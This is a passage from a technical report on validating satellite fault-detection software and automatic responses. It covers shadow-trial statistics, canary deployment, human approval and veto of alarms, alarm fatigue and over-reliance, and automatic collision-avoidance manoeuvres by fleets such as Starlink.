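The detector raised three false alarms, but the complete system would have made only one needless switch. The operator needs the first number to judge the detector and the second to compare with the limit for the response. The claim that the spare on satellite 287 would have taken over in time is a prediction, because nobody knows whether that spare would have started.

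### How long the trial has to last

If false alarms occur independently at a rate of $f$ per satellite-year, the probability of having none in $T$ satellite-years is $e^{-fT}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$e^{-fT}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05 per satellite-year, the operator needs 60 satellite-years without a false alarm. That takes 44 days with 500 satellites, but 60 years with one. If any false alarms occur, the trial has to be longer.

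| False alarms in the trial | Satellite-years needed to show a rate below 0.05 | Time with 500 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 44 days |
| 1 | 95 | 69 days |
| 2 | 126 | 92 days |
| 3 | 155 | 113 days |
| 5 | 210 | 154 days |

The team has to choose the row before the trial starts. If it plans for 44 days, has one false alarm and then extends the trial to 69 days, a detector with a true rate of 0.05 has almost an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension increases that chance.

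Three false alarms in 60 satellite-years put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 0.13 per satellite-year, which is below the earlier limit of 0.375 for safe mode but above the limit of 0.0375 for thruster control. A detector with a true rate of 0.053 has only a 4% chance of completing 60 satellite-years without a false alarm. The cage reduces needless responses to 0.0026 per satellite-year, which gives a trial of the same length an 86% chance of having none.

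### Why missed faults take longer

At 0.02 wheel faults per satellite-year, a trial of 60 satellite-years contains an average of 1.2 real faults, and there is a 30% chance that it contains none. If the detector catches all $n$ faults in a trial, the 95% lower bound on its recall is

$$r=0.05^{1/n}$$

| Faults caught without a miss | Recall this supports | Average time for the fleet to have this many faults |
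|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 37 days |
| 3 | 37% | 110 days |
| 9 | 72% | 11 months |
| 29 | 90% | 2.9 years |

A detector will often miss at least one fault in that time. If it caught 22 of 29 faults, or 76%, the result would only support a claim that its recall is at least about 59%. The calculation also includes only known faults. Engineers would soon notice a seized wheel, but if both they and the detector miss slow damage to a bearing, it won't be counted.

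Keeping the detector in shadow mode until 29 faults have occurred would lose the fleet nearly 1,100 days of service over 2.9 years. A detector with 75% recall would have caught about 22 of those faults, and in the earlier example each fault caught in time saves an average of 50 days.

The operator may not need such a high recall. With a false-alarm rate of 0.13 and the earlier costs, safe mode breaks even at a recall of 26%, so catching three faults out of three would be enough to support it. A missed fault leaves the satellite no worse off than it would be without the detector, as long as the existing protection is still in place, whereas a false alarm causes new harm. It is therefore reasonable to demand strong evidence about false alarms from the shadow trial and to rely more on fault injection for recall.

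### When 500 satellites are only one test

These calculations assume that each satellite provides independent evidence, but all 500 satellites run the same detector, and many of them meet the same conditions on the same day. Suppose false alarms come in groups of ten, with an overall rate of 0.05 false alarms per satellite-year. The groups then occur at a rate of 0.005 per satellite-year, so 60 satellite-years have a 74% chance of containing none, and the detector has a 74% chance of passing a trial designed to give it only a 5% chance.

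Adding satellites does not shorten the trial needed to limit the estimated rate of errors that affect the whole fleet at once. A 44-day trial (0.12 years) without a fleet-wide false alarm gives an upper bound of 25 such events a year. Showing that the rate is below one a year takes three years without one.

The extra radiation from a solar storm, for example, can disturb electronics on every satellite at the same time. If the detector raises no alarms during three storms, the result is closer to three tests than to 1,500, and the chance of false alarms in the next storm could still be as high as 63%. A software update that reaches the whole fleet also counts as one test, as does a new type of manoeuvre that every satellite performs in the same way.

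Eclipses vary with the season. If the fleet's orbits bring long eclipses only from May to August, a 44-day trial in October includes none. This matters particularly for a detector like Dijkstra's, whose training gave eclipses no weight, so it never learned what a normal one looks like. Real faults can also share a cause. If nine failing wheels all came from one bad batch of bearings, catching all nine would be little evidence that the detector can catch failures with other causes.

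The operator should therefore set minimum numbers of eclipse seasons, storms and software updates alongside the required satellite-years. A full year is a sensible minimum for a fleet whose conditions change with the seasons. At the example's false-alarm rate, a year would produce about 26 false alarms, giving an upper bound of 0.072 per satellite-year if the alarms were independent. The trial would not show how the detector performs on ten-year-old satellites. Monthly retraining would also complicate the result, because the year would cover 12 versions of the detector with about 42 satellite-years each.

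### Trials in orbit

Few alarm counts from live shadow trials of satellite fault detectors have been published. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) did use shadow mode in its flight test of neural-network attitude control. The network had authority to act, but the watchdog and safety guardrails monitoring it did not, and the laboratory recorded how each would have responded.

AFRL writes that the network steered the satellite to its objective within a single orbit. If the shadow run lasted one 90-minute orbit, seeing no false interventions would show only that the rate was below about 48 a day. Such a flight can show whether the software works in orbit, but a fleet operator would need far more time to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

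AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to run its Solo system in shadow mode before giving it full control of a spacecraft. Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what to do next, according to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*. It runs on top of the company's conventional flight software. On DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram asteroid probe, Solo will analyse live data and propose decisions that nobody carries out. It is then due to control another spacecraft, Autonomy-1, which will operate a NASA instrument for studying the Sun. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that Autonomy-1 is meant to complete its whole mission without a command from the ground after it separates from the rocket.

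Neither spacecraft had flown by mid-November 2026. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* gives a launch date in the fourth quarter of 2026, but the probe shares its launch with IM-3, a lunar lander built by Intuitive Machines. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that NASA's schedule now lists IM-3 for early 2027. Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* reports that Intuitive Machines' chief executive is aiming for March or April. Autonomy-1 is also due in 2027, on the first flight of a new rocket. Unless Autonomy-1 is delayed too, AstroForge may have little time to learn from the shadow trial before Solo takes control.

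A longer trial would help only up to a point. Six months without a false alarm would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at six a year. Two years would lower it to 1.5, but AstroForge gives DeepSpace-2 a lifespan of two years at most. The two spacecraft also have different tasks, so some situations on Autonomy-1 will be new to Solo. The shadow trial could still reveal gross errors, such as a needless action every day, but the company will have to look for rare errors mainly through simulation and ground tests.

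The European ground systems come closer to the operating time needed to estimate a false-alarm rate. DLR and the French space agency use ATHMoS and NOSTRADAMUS daily, and could turn that use into something like a shadow trial by judging whether each past alarm was real and working out which response it would have triggered. EUMETSAT's impact detector provides a small example. It found nine unexplained candidates in just over five years of recorded data, and if all nine were false, an automatic response would have acted needlessly once or twice a year. DLR plans to evaluate ATHMoS on CAPTn-1 in 2027, which may provide better figures for onboard detection.

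### Canary deployment

In a canary deployment, the detector has authority to act in only a small share of cases. The operator could let it switch wheels on five of the 500 satellites, so that a serious mistake would affect at most 1% of the fleet. Unlike in a shadow trial, the operator could then see what the response does to a real satellite, including whether the spare wheel starts and how far the pointing drifts during the switch.

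Canary deployment is common for websites, where even a small share of the traffic produces thousands of cases an hour. Wheel alarms are much rarer. With the safety cage in place, there would be about eight wheel switches a year across the whole fleet, so a group of five satellites would have one about every 12 years. A group of a hundred would have one or two a year, but a fault in the response could then affect a fifth of the fleet.

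A small group is therefore useful mainly if engineers also force alarms on it when they can watch the switch and reverse it. Ten forced switches on five satellites would provide more evidence about the response than decades of waiting for alarms. The other 495 satellites can run the same version in shadow mode, and a burst of false alarms there would be a reason to suspend the detector's authority over the five.

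## Human review of alarms and responses

A real alarm may come at night or between ground contacts, so the operator has to decide in advance what part people will play. A person could approve each response, veto it within a set time, review it afterwards, or only set the rules. ECSS lists a human decision, "for example with the use of veto rights", among the tools for building a safety cage. It suggests this tool for high risks that the other tools don't cover, or when trust in the software is limited.

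### Approval, veto, later review and rules

If a response needs an operator's approval, the satellite does nothing until it receives an answer, so a lost radio link can leave a correctly detected fault unaddressed. If the operator has only a veto, the satellite goes ahead unless it is told not to, so a lost link makes the response fully automatic.

| Arrangement | Responses it suits | How it fails |
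|---|---|---|
| A person approves each response | Irreversible ones to slow faults, such as using propellant | Approval comes too late, or the person approves out of habit |
| A person may veto within a set time | Reversible ones to faults that take hours | The time runs out before anyone has looked at the alarm |
| A person reviews afterwards | Fast, reversible ones, such as a wheel switch | The harm is permanent, or the mistake repeats before the review |
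| A person only sets the rules | Ones needed within minutes, or too often to review individually | A wrong or outdated rule affects every alarm it covers |

On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking from the cooling system into the cabin. Software automatically stopped the ventilation, so people on the station and on the ground had to review the response after it had begun. The crew isolated themselves in the Russian part of the station. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes how controllers noticed that other expected signs of a leak were missing. They traced the alarm to a wrong indication from a data-handling unit and cleared it by restarting the unit. It made sense to act before the diagnosis because the crew could turn the ventilation back on but could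 not undo ammonia poisoning.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a US Air Force programme that includes a design for people who only set the rules. On a mock-up screen, operators turn safety constraints on or off, set their values and drag them into order of priority. A timeline is meant to show when and why the safety software intervened. Such a screen also creates room for new mistakes. An engineer could turn off the daily limit on wheel switches for a test, for example, and forget to turn it back on.

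On the same satellite, human review can come before some responses and after others. The wheel detector could switch wheels by itself and engineers could review the switch at the next contact, while any return from safe mode would wait for an engineer's approval.

### Whether there is time for a review

Approval is possible only if the time to damage is longer than the wait for ground contact, the diagnosis and the sending of the command put together:

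$$T_{\text{damage}}>T_{\text{contact}}+T_{\text{diagnosis}}+T_{\text{command}}$$

Suppose a satellite in low orbit has ten minutes of contact with the ground, then 90 minutes without any. The first symptom of a fault triggers an alarm just after a contact ends, so engineers don't see it until the next contact, 90 minutes later. If they then need five minutes to diagnose the fault and one minute to send a command, the command reaches the satellite 96 minutes after the alarm.

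If operators need 30 minutes for the diagnosis, the delays add up to 121 minutes, but the command would not arrive until minute 191. The contact ends at minute 100, before they finish the diagnosis, and the next contact starts at minute 190.

| Time to damage | Five-minute diagnosis | 30-minute diagnosis | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Too late | Too late | Automatic response within set rules, reviewed afterwards |
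| 3 hours | 84 minutes to spare | 11 minutes too late | Veto, or approval with more ground contact |
| 2 days | 46 hours to spare | 45 hours to spare | Approval |

For the ten-minute fault, a review would be possible only if the alarm came early in a contact and engineers decided almost at once.

With a 30-minute diagnosis, the three-hour fault passes the test on paper, since 121 minutes is less than 180, but fails it in practice. Extra ground stations that left no gap between contacts longer than 60 minutes would bring the command forward to minute 131. Without them, the satellite could report the alarm at minute 90 and start the wheel switch at minute 170 unless somebody vetoes it. Engineers couldn't finish a full diagnosis during the ten-minute contact, but they could recognise that a planned calibration had caused the alarm and veto the switch. A 60-minute veto period would end before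 the satellite was in contact, so engineers couldn't use it.

Two days is ample time to review an alarm only if somebody is on duty. If nobody works over the weekend, an alarm raised at 6 p.m. on Friday will be 62 hours old by 8 a.m. on Monday.

Detection and the response also take time. If the detector takes 30 minutes to recognise the three-hour fault and the wheel switch takes five, the margin with a five-minute diagnosis falls from 84 minutes to 49.

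### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many alarms that need no action may respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. All the ESA engineers who worked with Kotowski and colleagues ranked avoiding false alarms first, because frequent false alarms make them trust and use automated detectors less. Their other priorities, in order, were identifying the affected channels, avoiding repeated alarms for the same anomaly, accurately identifying when the anomaly began, and marking its full duration. This ranking doesn't measure how often engineers overlook real alarms.

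*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports a survey of 26 air traffic controllers who had experienced false warnings of conflicts between aircraft. Nineteen said the warnings increased their workload, and ten said they became less aware of the overall situation. These are the controllers' own impressions, so they don't show whether anyone made more mistakes.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room experiment in which 92 chemical engineering students and staff dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group received every alarm, while another had a system that filtered out less critical ones. The groups had similar error rates on two simpler faults, but the group with the filter made fewer errors on the third, which caused a flood of alarms.

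A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the filter had no effect. But the comparison between these two groups included 31 statistical tests, and one or two of them would probably look significant by chance. The experiment also tested a flood of alarms lasting minutes, whereas satellite controllers may face occasional false alarms for years.

With its confirmation rule, the invented fleet's detector raises about 34 alarms a year, or one every 11 days. That workload is manageable, but nearly four out of five alarms are false, so engineers may come to expect false alarms. A faulty software update could also set off hundreds of alarms at once. The operator should combine alarms with the same likely cause into one alert and list alerts by how soon they need a decision.

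### Over-reliance on the detector

A person can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong alarm because the software is usually right. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 56 engineering students and a simulated space capsule whose life-support system developed faults. Fourteen worked alone, and the other 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. For some students, the aid also recommended repairs, or carried them out once the student approved.

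The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, and the students had all the data they needed to do so. Even so, 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings needed to find the mistake. The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent less time on each reading than those who caught it, so some may have looked at the evidence without taking it in. A log showing that an engineer opened the right plots before approving a response is therefore weak evidence of a proper check.

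The aid still improved the students' overall results. They got nearly all the other diagnoses right, compared with 91% for the students working alone, so their total was about 98% even with the wrong diagnosis included. An operator might accept occasional over-reliance on software that is almost always right, if the mistakes are mild. Over-reliance would be much harder to accept with a detector whose precision is 22% and a response that uses propellant.

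The exact percentages may not apply to professional controllers, since the students had only two days of experience and saw only one wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar simulations in which 21% to 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Participants were more likely to skip their checks if they had never seen the aid fail, so training should include wrong alarms.

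More automation doesn't necessarily make people less careful. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared levels of automation in another life-support simulation. Some operators received a diagnosis and advice on recovery, while others had software that carried out the recovery unless they withheld approval or vetoed it. In 10% of the trials, Lorenz and colleagues made the automated support fail completely. This slowed fault identification more for the operators who had received only advice than for the others, who had used the time they saved to study the faults.

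Manzey and colleagues point out that the veto had a fixed time limit, so the groups were under different time pressure, and that the results depended strongly on practice. The experiment is a reason to try automatic recovery with human oversight, but it doesn't settle whether approval or a veto works better.

Manzey and colleagues summarize a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots performed worse with wrong software advice about ice on the aircraft than with no advice. The effect was stronger when the software recommended an action as well as describing the ice.

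The detector's precision probably affects which mistake reviewers make. If 97% of alarms are false, as in the example without confirmation, an engineer who rejects every alarm is nearly always right but misses every real fault. With confirmation and the safety cage's friction test, about 84% of the remaining alarms are real, and approving all of them easily becomes a habit. Better automatic checks can therefore reduce alarm fatigue but increase over-reliance.

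### What a reviewer needs to see

The alert should contain enough evidence for an engineer to disagree with it. For wheel 2, it could include the following.

| Information | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Affected channels | Current is 0.5 amperes instead of the expected 0.4; temperature is rising; speed is normal | Is the bearing worn, or is the current sensor faulty? |
| Recent commands | No turn, calibration or change of wheel speed in the past hour | Did a planned operation cause the change? |
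| Similar past events | Two earlier cases, one a worn bearing and one a faulty sensor | What did engineers find last time? |
| Proposed action | Start the spare, then stop wheel 2 | Can engineers reverse it, and what does it use up? |
| Deadline | The switch starts at minute 170 unless vetoed | Is there time to investigate further? |

The list of channels should include those that haven't changed. In the space station alarm, the absence of other signs of ammonia led controllers to the faulty unit. For wheel 2, an unchanged temperature would suggest a faulty sensor.

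Showing more than one explanation may also help. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* adapts the ammonia alarm to a crewed flight to Mars, where the communication delay would rule out live help from the ground. Software ranks three possible causes: a real leak, a false indication and a different cooling fault. A robot then checks for ammonia, giving the crew evidence from a source other than the unit that raised the alarm.

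### Explaining a neural network's alarm

An engineer can't tell from an anomaly score what kind of change an autoencoder has detected. In their April 2026 study, Capelli and colleagues add a description, which they call a peephole, to each alarm. It estimates the shape of the disturbance, such as an offset or an impulse, or which reaction wheel it affects.

The method uses the layer of the network that produces the compressed version of the telemetry. It reduces the signals in that layer to 50 numbers and calculates how likely they are to belong to each of 50 clusters of similar signals. The team has already used artificial anomalies to measure which types occur in each cluster. With $d_j$ for the probability that an alarm belongs to cluster $j$, and $U_{ij}$ for the share of anomalies in that cluster that have label $i$, the probability of the label is

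$$p_i=\sum_j U_{ij}d_j$$

Suppose an alarm has a 70% chance of belonging to a cluster in which 80% of the examples were offsets, and a 30% chance of belonging to one in which 40% were. The peephole then gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%, that the disturbance is an offset. Capelli and colleagues did not use a second neural network for this step because it would also have been hard to interpret and might have needed too much computing power for a satellite.

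The label describes the shape of the change but not its cause. A worn bearing and a faulty current sensor can both produce an offset. As described earlier, the labels for the affected wheel are also biased towards the first wheel.

Capelli and colleagues showed that the explanatory labels often match the artificial anomalies, and that the label for one real anomaly fits its telemetry. They did not test the labels on people, so it is unknown whether engineers would make better decisions with them. A wrong label could also make a false alarm more convincing.

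### The Aerospace Corporation and Google tool

Engineers responsible for large constellations often have to gather the evidence about an alarm themselves. According to The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution* (2026), they switch between separate screens for the satellite's telemetry, its payload and the ground network, and spend "critical minutes" working out whether the alarm is real.

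The proof-of-concept tool that the corporation built with Google combines this information. It monitors every satellite for unusual behaviour and compares anomalies with recent payload tasks and space weather. For example, it is meant to detect a momentum wheel that oscillates only when a particular payload is on. It then gives the engineer an analysis of possible root causes.

Engineers remain responsible for judging the tool's recommendations and choosing the response, Military & Aerospace Electronics reports. This makes a wrong suggestion less dangerous than a wrong automatic action, but the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment were also free to reject the diagnosis. The corporation's announcement gives no error rates or decision times, so there is no public evidence yet of how well engineers work with the tool.

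In the formaldehyde plant study, Amazu and colleagues gave one group an AI system that detected faults early, explained the possible consequences and listed the steps for recovery. This group reacted and recovered faster on the two simpler faults than a group that had only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. On the hardest fault, which produced a flood of alarms, the group with the AI system acknowledged more alarms but showed no significant improvement in errors or outcomes. Satellite operators should therefore include difficult cases when testing such a tool.

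### Testing the reviewers

The operator can test a review by planting cases with known answers among the real alerts. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) recommends an earlier step, in which operators watch how the software responds to past telemetry and judge whether it behaves properly. Planted cases also test the operators' decisions.

| Planted case | Correct decision | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
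| False alarm from a faulty current sensor | Reject the response | A needless wheel switch |
| Worn bearing, correct alarm | Approve before the deadline | A real fault rejected or approved too late |
| Worn bearing, alarm names the wrong wheel | Reject it and identify the right wheel | Acceptance of a wrong diagnosis |
| Worn bearing, no alarm | Notice the fault in the telemetry | Reliance on the detector to find everything |

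Engineers should know that some cases are planted but not which ones, and they have to treat every alert as real. The control-centre software must stop commands for planted cases from reaching a satellite.

Suppose the operator plants 30 false alarms and 30 correct ones for slow wheel faults. Reviewers approve six of the false alarms and 27 of the correct ones, but three of the 27 approvals come too late, so they would save 24 of the 30 wheels. At these rates, if the fleet has 26.3 false alarms and 7.5 correct ones a year, the detector and reviewers together would start 5.3 needless responses and catch six of the ten real faults in time. The table uses the same costs and savings as before.

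| Response | Net days gained a year without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to spare wheel | 372 | 299 |
| Safe mode | 322 | 289 |
| Thruster control | −151 | 195 |

In this example, requiring approval makes thruster control worthwhile but makes the other two responses worse, because reviewers lose more days by rejecting real faults or approving them too late than they save by preventing needless responses. Reviewers approved 20% of the planted false alarms, but there were only 30, so the true rate could be as high as 36%. Even at 36%, thruster control would gain about 110 days a year.

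The operator has to test people and the detector together, because the detector's answer influences theirs. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 43% of the students with a diagnostic aid misidentified the fault, compared with 7% of those without one.

Recording reviewers' decisions before and after they see the detector's explanation can show how the explanation influences them. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this method with people reviewing alerts about attacks on drones. One of its measures reflects how often people keep a correct judgement when the AI disagrees. For example, if 20 engineers correctly judge that wheel 2 is healthy, and eight change their minds after reading a wrong explanation, 60% have kept the correct judgement.

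Decision times need the same attention, and an average isn't enough. If the average is six minutes but a quarter of the decisions take more than nine, a quarter of the commands will miss a ten-minute contact. The test should include night shifts and several alarms at once, since people are likely to be slowest then.

Planted alarms also add to the reviewers' workload. Thirty false alarms a year would more than double the number of alarms the fleet's engineers receive and could cause the fatigue the operator is trying to measure. It is better to run most of them in simulator sessions and mix only a few into live operations.

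## Automatic collision-avoidance manoeuvres

Satellites already fire their thrusters automatically to avoid collisions. SpaceX's Starlink fleet does so more than 30,000 times a month, and operators have far more experience with this automatic response than with any other described here. The usual trigger is a calculated collision probability, not a learned anomaly detector, so the record doesn't show that a detector like the one for wheel 2 would be safe. It does show what evidence operators can collect about an automatic thruster firing, and where they can still be misled by a well-understood calculation.

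### From tracking data to a thruster firing

The US Space Surveillance Network tracks objects in orbit with radar and telescopes, and some operators add predictions of their own satellites' paths. When a satellite is predicted to pass close to another object, an event called a conjunction, its operator receives a conjunction data message. The message gives the time of closest approach, the predicted miss distance, and each object's position and velocity, with their uncertainties. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) reports that ESA typically gets about three messages a day during the week before a close approach, and that the uncertainties shrink as the approach gets nearer.

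The operator's software then calculates the probability of a collision. Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model*, describe the usual method. It looks at the encounter in a flat plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. If $R$ is the combined radius of the two objects, $(x_m, y_m)$ the predicted miss, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the uncertainties in the two directions, the probability is

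$$P_c=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\iint_{x^2+y^2\le R^2}\exp\left[-\frac{(x-x_m)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(y-y_m)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right]dx\,dy$$

When the uncertainty $\sigma$ is the same in both directions and much larger than the objects, this is close to

$$P_c\approx\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the predicted miss distance.

Suppose one of the 500 satellites in the invented fleet is due to pass 500 metres from a piece of debris. The combined radius is 10 metres and the uncertainty is 350 metres, so the collision probability is about 1 in 6,800. This exceeds the operator's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the satellite has to move.

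The planning software searches for a small burn that puts enough distance between the satellite and the other object. Changing the satellite's speed by one centimetre per second shifts it about 2.6 kilometres along its orbit after a day, but only about 0.2 kilometres after two hours, so waiting for better data means the burn requires more propellant. If the burn increases the miss distance to two kilometres, the collision probability drops below one in a billion.

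The new path could still bring the satellite close to another object, so the operator compares it with the predicted paths of other known objects before the burn. If there is another conjunction, the software plans a different burn. The satellite then fires its thrusters, and the operator publishes the new path so that others can plan around it.

### Why poor tracking data can make a collision look unlikely

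The calculated probability depends on the uncertainty in the objects' positions. The table applies the formula to the same two objects with different uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | Best estimate is a direct hit | Best estimate is a 500-metre miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 50 million |
| 350 metres | 1 in 2,450 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 1 kilometre | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10 kilometres | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |

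With an uncertainty of one kilometre, the collision probability is only 1 in 20,000 even when the best estimate is a direct hit, so an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would do nothing. This effect is called probability dilution. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) argues that it makes collision probability a misleading measure of risk, because poor data guarantee a low value whether or not the satellites are about to collide. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) treats it as a case of a wider statistical problem, in which a method reliably assigns high confidence to a false statement.

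If the uncertainty really is one kilometre, on average about one in 20,000 such encounters will end in a collision. But the probability can be this low either because the objects are known to be far apart or because their positions are poorly known. Another radar measurement would be likely to change the decision only in the second case.

A lower threshold for collision probability makes it possible to flag a predicted direct hit when the objects' positions are more uncertain. For objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, the collision probability for a predicted direct hit stays above 1 in 10,000 only while the position uncertainty is below about 700 metres. It stays above 3 in 10 million until the uncertainty reaches about 13 kilometres.

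Overstated accuracy is harder to guard against. If an operator claims an uncertainty of 100 metres when it is really 350, the calculated probability of collision for a predicted 500-metre miss is 1 in 50 million instead of 1 in 6,800. In its half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) complains that some operators publish uncertainties that are too small, and even physically implausible paths.

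### What a low threshold costs

Many operators move a satellite in low orbit when the probability of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000. ESA uses thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for its missions, according to Uriot and colleagues, and starts monitoring a conjunction at about a tenth of the threshold. SpaceX's satellites move at 3 in 10 million, and the company also applies criteria based on miss distance.

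Nearly every manoeuvre is therefore needless in hindsight, whichever threshold the operator uses. Under the break-even rule, that is acceptable if a needless manoeuvre does very little harm compared with a collision. For a satellite with 1,000 days of service left, and counting only the loss of that satellite, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 makes sense if a needless manoeuvre loses the operator less than 2.4 hours of service. At SpaceX's threshold, the limit is 26 seconds. That lower threshold is easier to justify when the operator also counts the harm from collision debris, particularly if thousands of its other satellites are nearby.

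Frequent manoeuvres also cause problems for other operators, because their predictions of a satellite's path go out of date when it moves. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that tracking systems can lose a satellite for hours or days if its operator doesn't share its path. SpaceX updates its published paths every hour, which limits this problem.

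### Starlink's manoeuvres and failures

From 1 December 2025 to 31 May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres. The older generation made 65,137, an annual rate of about 36 per satellite, and the newer generation made 142,015, an annual rate of about 46 per satellite. At the higher rate, the invented fleet would make 23,000 manoeuvres a year, or about 63 a day, which would be a lot for people to approve one by one.

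| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two figures come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and the third from *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The counts are a poor measure of how dangerous the orbits have become. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* notes that SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring around the time of the first big jump. The latest rise, of 39%, probably has other causes, such as more satellites and more traffic, since TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* reports that the threshold was already 3 in 10 million in the previous period.

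In the filing, SpaceX also reports 22 "outages", events in which a satellite didn't reduce the risk as much as intended, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. SpaceX blames 19 of them on poor or late predictions for the other object. Five of those 19 involved one badly tracked spacecraft with long booms, and five involved newly launched satellites that had not yet been properly screened. The other three outages happened when Space-Track, the US website that distributes the warnings, was unavailable.

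SpaceX attributes none of the 22 to its own planning software or thrusters. That is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because the satellites carry out the response constantly, while the incoming data are largely outside the company's control. If the data service stops working, every satellite that relies on it also loses its warnings at the same time.

The count also excludes objects that nobody tracks. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) reports over 1.2 million debris pieces larger than one centimetre, while Bug's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025* gives about 40,000 tracked objects. Most pieces that could damage a satellite therefore never cause a warning, so the number of failures per warning is a poor measure of the total risk.

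### When both satellites can move

Unlike debris, an active satellite can also manoeuvre to avoid a collision, which can cancel out the other satellite's manoeuvre. If two satellites are on course to collide and both automatically climb by one kilometre, they are still on course to collide. The four small satellites of NASA's Starling mission fly at the same altitude as Starlink, and both fleets manoeuvre automatically. Newman and Hejduk warned in 2024 that satellites from the two fleets would risk colliding unless somebody screened each planned manoeuvre beforehand.

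Screening normally runs every eight hours, which is slow for satellites that plan their own manoeuvres. SpaceX therefore built a faster service with NASA. An operator submits a satellite's planned path, quickly receives a list of close approaches and can accept responsibility for moving, so the other side knows to stay on its published path. NASA reports that in an experiment called Starling 1.5, Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. This shows that the procedure can work in orbit, but NASA's account omits the number of attempts and failures needed to estimate its reliability. The extended mission is due to end in December 2026, according to ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*.

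Faster screening also helps avoid needless manoeuvres. Starling's project manager says the team occasionally makes a manoeuvre that it would have found unnecessary if it could have waited. SpaceX says its newer system, Stargaze, uses observations from nearly 30,000 star trackers on its satellites and returns screening results within minutes.

SpaceX uses another arrangement when a satellite crosses Starlink's orbits on its way elsewhere. The crossing satellite is responsible for manoeuvring until a set time before the close approach, which might be 12 hours, and Starlink is responsible after that. If the crossing satellite's thruster fails, or it moves too little, the Starlink satellite can still act. The handover time has to be clear, or a late manoeuvre by the crossing satellite could coincide with Starlink's.

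All of these methods rely on operators sharing their plans, and many don't. According to WFTV, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that happened within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Starlink encountered some 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared the satellites' paths. Operators can also disagree about whether a manoeuvre was announced. TechRider reports that SpaceX accused the Japanese company Astroscale of moving a spacecraft without notice, and Astroscale replied that it had announced the manoeuvre in advance.

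ESA's Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM) project includes a way to settle such disagreements. Operators would exchange planned manoeuvres on a common platform, which would apply agreed rules to decide who moves and refer unresolved cases to a mediator. In August 2025, the prototype still ran on the ground, where it could issue alerts and design manoeuvres for controllers to carry out. ESA was preparing to test it in orbit, both as software on other missions and on a dedicated spacecraft.

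CREAM also includes machine learning. Gugeanu (2026), in *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems*, describes models trained on past messages to predict how a conjunction will develop. A tool uses these models to recommend manoeuvres. The team plans to validate both the tool and the coordination platform in shadow mode.

### ESA's competition on predicting collision risk

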